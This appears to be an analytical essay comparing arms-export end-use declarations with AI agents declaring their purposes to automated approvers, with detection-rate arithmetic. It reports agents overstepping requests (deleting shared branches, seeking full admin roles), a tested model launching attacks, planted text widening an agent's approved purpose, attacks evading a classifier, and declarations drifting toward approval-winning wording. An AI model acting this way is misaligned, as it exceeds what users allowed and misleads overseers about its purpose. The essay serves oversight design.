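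These limits do little to stop a slower drift in how agents state their purpose. If developers train an agent on tasks it completed, they also reward the wording that got its actions approved. People who write instructions for agents will copy phrases that have won approval. Statements can drift toward such wording without any person or agent deciding to lie.

Declarations should become weaker evidence of whether a request is harmful as their likelihood ratio moves toward 1. This prediction is wrong if, on the same kinds of task, declarations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones as well after a year of use as they did in the first month.

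### Trusted intermediaries will be used as cover

Some weapons reached Syria through the US government, whose certificates few exporters would have questioned. The chip trade also has many intermediaries. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors that sell mostly through small resellers around the world. The original seller is not responsible for a resale unless it knew of a plan to divert the chips. They add that one defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

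Agents often hand part of a job to another agent. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so a task that no user requested looks authorized. Anthropic's classifier checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it is still clear that the first agent came up with it.

Ordinary programs can also provide cover. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered anything run through Python or a similar program. Python runs whatever script it receives, so a user who trusts Python in this way has also approved every script the agent might write. (Auto mode ignores rules this broad.)

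The prediction is wrong if harmful requests arrive through trusted programs and other agents no more often than harmless requests do.

### Broad purposes will be stretched

India read "peaceful purposes" as covering a nuclear explosion. AI agents have already stretched the meaning of much more ordinary phrases. One of Anthropic's users asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project, and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. When a user asked for read-only access to billing, an agent sought a role with full administrative control.

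The user supplied the purpose in all three cases. An agent that writes its own declaration has more freedom, because it can choose a phrase such as "repository maintenance" that covers both the requested deletion and several other deletions. It may do this sincerely, since a broad phrase is often an accurate summary of the work.

This prediction has the most support so far, but that support comes from a few incidents, which is too few to tell how often the problem occurs. A better test would give agents the same tasks under broad and narrow statements of purpose, then show users what the agents did. The prediction is wrong if users object equally often in both cases.

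### Checks without follow-up will lose their effect

Commerce Department specialists left 15 of 94 unverified buyers off their watch list, so the failed check did not slow those buyers' next orders. Avellar and Grunewald likewise say that all the checks they propose can detect a violation, but that somebody still has to investigate and act.

Some AI schemes depend on follow-up in the same way. Microsoft's default setting lets an unplanned action proceed and raises an alert. If Claude Code's classifier finds a problem in work that a second agent has finished, it passes on the results with a warning. That can be enough if the first agent or a person takes the warning seriously.

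Without follow-up, however, controls would lose their effect differently with agents. A buyer who sees that nobody follows up may take more risks, but an agent often carries nothing over from one session to the next. Still, a fault that nobody corrects is present in every copy of the agent, and employees who see hundreds of alerts lead to nothing will probably stop reading them.

Researchers could test the prediction by comparing companies that change a rule after each confirmed alert with companies that only store their alerts. The prediction is wrong if both groups have the same rate of repeat incidents six months later.

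### What an AI approver can do that a licensing officer cannot

Software that approves AI agents' requests can log every one. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a design in which each request produces a signed entry with the agent, the tool, the details of the call, the decision and the time. No AI model takes part in the decision, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. The software also refuses a request if the agent's credentials have expired or the rules are unavailable. In American export licensing, by contrast, officials treat an agency's silence as consent if it misses its 30-day deadline.

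An AI approver can retrieve any logged action in seconds, but export officials have no record that convenient. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship each one to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The AI agent's log covers only the company's own systems, though, so the approver can see that the customer table went to a charting website but not what the website did with it.

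Permission can also be far narrower than a license. The UT Austin design ties approval to one exact action, but asking a person about every step would be tiresome. *Sapien* (2026) instead has a language model read the user's task and the tools' documentation before the agent starts, then write rules for that task alone. The agent has not yet opened any web pages or files, so instructions hidden in them cannot influence the rules. The rules can still be wrong if the user's request was vague or the model misread it.

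Some of an agent's actions can be delayed or undone, and the Austin slides sort actions by consequence. An agent can edit a separate copy of a project without asking, but it needs exact approval to send an email, and deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure. A licensing officer could not have recalled the missile that reached Islamic State, and an AI approver cannot undo every action either. For example, a stranger who has copied a customer table will still have the copy.

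The biggest advantage may be that researchers can test the same agent repeatedly. The UK AI Security Institute could put Mythos 5 back in the same situation and count its attacks, whereas nobody could have repeated the ammunition sale to General Gueï 25 times to see how often the ammunition ended up in Liberia. The test results are still only a rough guide to how an agent behaves in real work.

Testers can attack the approver as well. Apollo Research, a UK company that studies AI safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into coding sessions. Anthropic used some to improve its classifier and never saw the rest. Across both sets, the share of attacks that got past the classifier fell from 12% to 7%.

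### Where an AI approver is worse off

A trafficker who lies about a shipment knows where it is going, so investigators can look for a message or an accomplice that reveals the truth. An AI agent may be sincerely wrong about its reasons, and then there may be no true account to find. Asking it again could just produce another plausible explanation.

An agent's purpose can also change between one action and the next because of something it reads, whereas a factory that wants gauges for making semiconductors will not switch to enriching uranium because of a sentence in the gauges' manual. Sato's draft warns that the declaration itself is vulnerable too, since a phrase such as "also authorize access to" another system, hidden in the text that defines a session, could widen the approved purpose before any work begins.

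AI agents make too many requests for human reviewers to do most of what licensing officers do. The Commerce Department completed 1,840 end-use checks in a year, and a large company's agents could make that many requests in a morning. If a person has to read each declaration, review will either slow the work badly or become a habit of clicking "approve". OpenAI says Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with its automated reviewer than in manual mode.

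Finally, an agent is hard to penalize. It has no money or liberty to lose, so a fine falls on the company that operates it. The company can shut the agent down, but a fresh copy will behave the same way. The deterrence condition for buyers therefore applies to the operator, who may not have known what the agent was doing. Operators can have the developer retrain the model, a remedy that exporters lack. But if that training rewards the agent for getting its declarations approved, it may improve the agent's wording more than its conduct.

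### A day with 10,000 requests

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests a day and 50 of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer who checks 100 requests at random each day will find 0.5 harmful ones on average, and none on about six days in ten.

Suppose an automated check examines every action, detects 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 140 requests, 40 of them harmful, and miss the other ten harmful ones.

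An approver that relied on declarations would do much worse if agents resembled the invented buyers in the earlier example, where 3% of dishonest buyers and 1% of honest ones refused to sign. If 3% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones came with an unacceptable statement, the approver would stop one or two harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones.

The automated check's result depends heavily on its error rates, and published rates vary widely. The table applies several of these rates to the same hypothetical day.

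| Method | Harmful requests found, out of 50 | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect review of 100 at random | 0.5 | 0 |
| Declarations alone (invented rates) | 1.5 | 100 |
| Automated check, 80% detection and 1% false alarms | 40 | 100 |
| Claude Code's classifier, quick first stage only | 47 | 846 |
| Claude Code's classifier, both stages | 42 | 40 |
| Auto mode, rates from an outside benchmark | 10 | 1,972 |

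The two classifier rows use Anthropic's own tests, which included only 52 real harmful actions. The last row uses a benchmark from researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The researchers varied how specific the instructions were and how far the damage could spread. Another Claude model judged the results, with some human checking. The 81% covers the whole system. Some of the misses may be due to Claude Code letting agents edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier. A company should measure these rates on its own work before relying on any of them.

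Somebody also has to review the 140 flagged requests. When Anthropic showed paid testers a set of dangerous commands, they caught 13.6% of them, while auto mode caught 89%. Reviewers who did no better than the testers would stop only about five of the 40 harmful requests. They would probably be more careful if more than a quarter of the requests they saw were harmful, but it is still safer for the check to block an action until a person overrules it.

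The company can also use a sandbox to reduce the number of requests that need review. In an illustrative OpenAI snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which refused seven. If all 50 harmful requests in the invented day were among 720 sent for review, a random sample of 100 from that group would contain about seven of them, compared with 0.5 in a sample from all 10,000. This helps only if the sandbox prevents harm from everything inside it.

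Random review is still useful for finding what the automated check misses, but it is slow. With ten harmful requests among the 9,860 unflagged ones, reviewing a random 100 each day would find one about every ten days.

### Whether agents have any reason to lie

One largely fair objection is that export control deals with people who profit from deception, while most AI agents have no motive to lie. A coding agent gains nothing by stealing a customer table, and Anthropic designed its classifier mainly for overeager agents and honest mistakes.

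But an agent can make a false declaration without lying. It may repeat a purpose that a dishonest user or a web page supplied, or it may have convinced itself of whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, as Mythos 5 appears to have done.

The objection does show that declarations can be more useful for AI agents than for arms brokers. A broker will hide a false assumption if doing so helps the sale, whereas an honest agent may state one, as Opus 4.7 did about its target. An approver should therefore check declarations for signs of a mistake. A declaration with no such signs is weak grounds for approval, because an agent following planted instructions can write one just as easily.

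### Whether the record is reason enough

Others, including Sato, argue that declarations are useful as a record, even if they are poor evidence when they are made. False certificates have helped export investigators in this way, and storing a few sentences with each action takes very few resources.

The record is useful only if later events could contradict it. An auditor can check "send regional totals to the charting site for page 3" against the file and the finished report, but "for the quarterly report" is too broad to check this way. With 10,000 declarations a day, software would also have to do most of the checking, and matching action names, as in Sato's draft, would not be enough.

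An agent's recorded declaration can also do harm if the approver reads it before deciding, as Anthropic's tests of its classifier suggest. A company can avoid this by logging the declaration first and withholding it from the approver until after the decision. Investigators would still have the record, and the agent could not use persuasive wording to win approval. A separate reviewer could then check the declaration for mistakes and stop an approved action, but could not allow a refused one.
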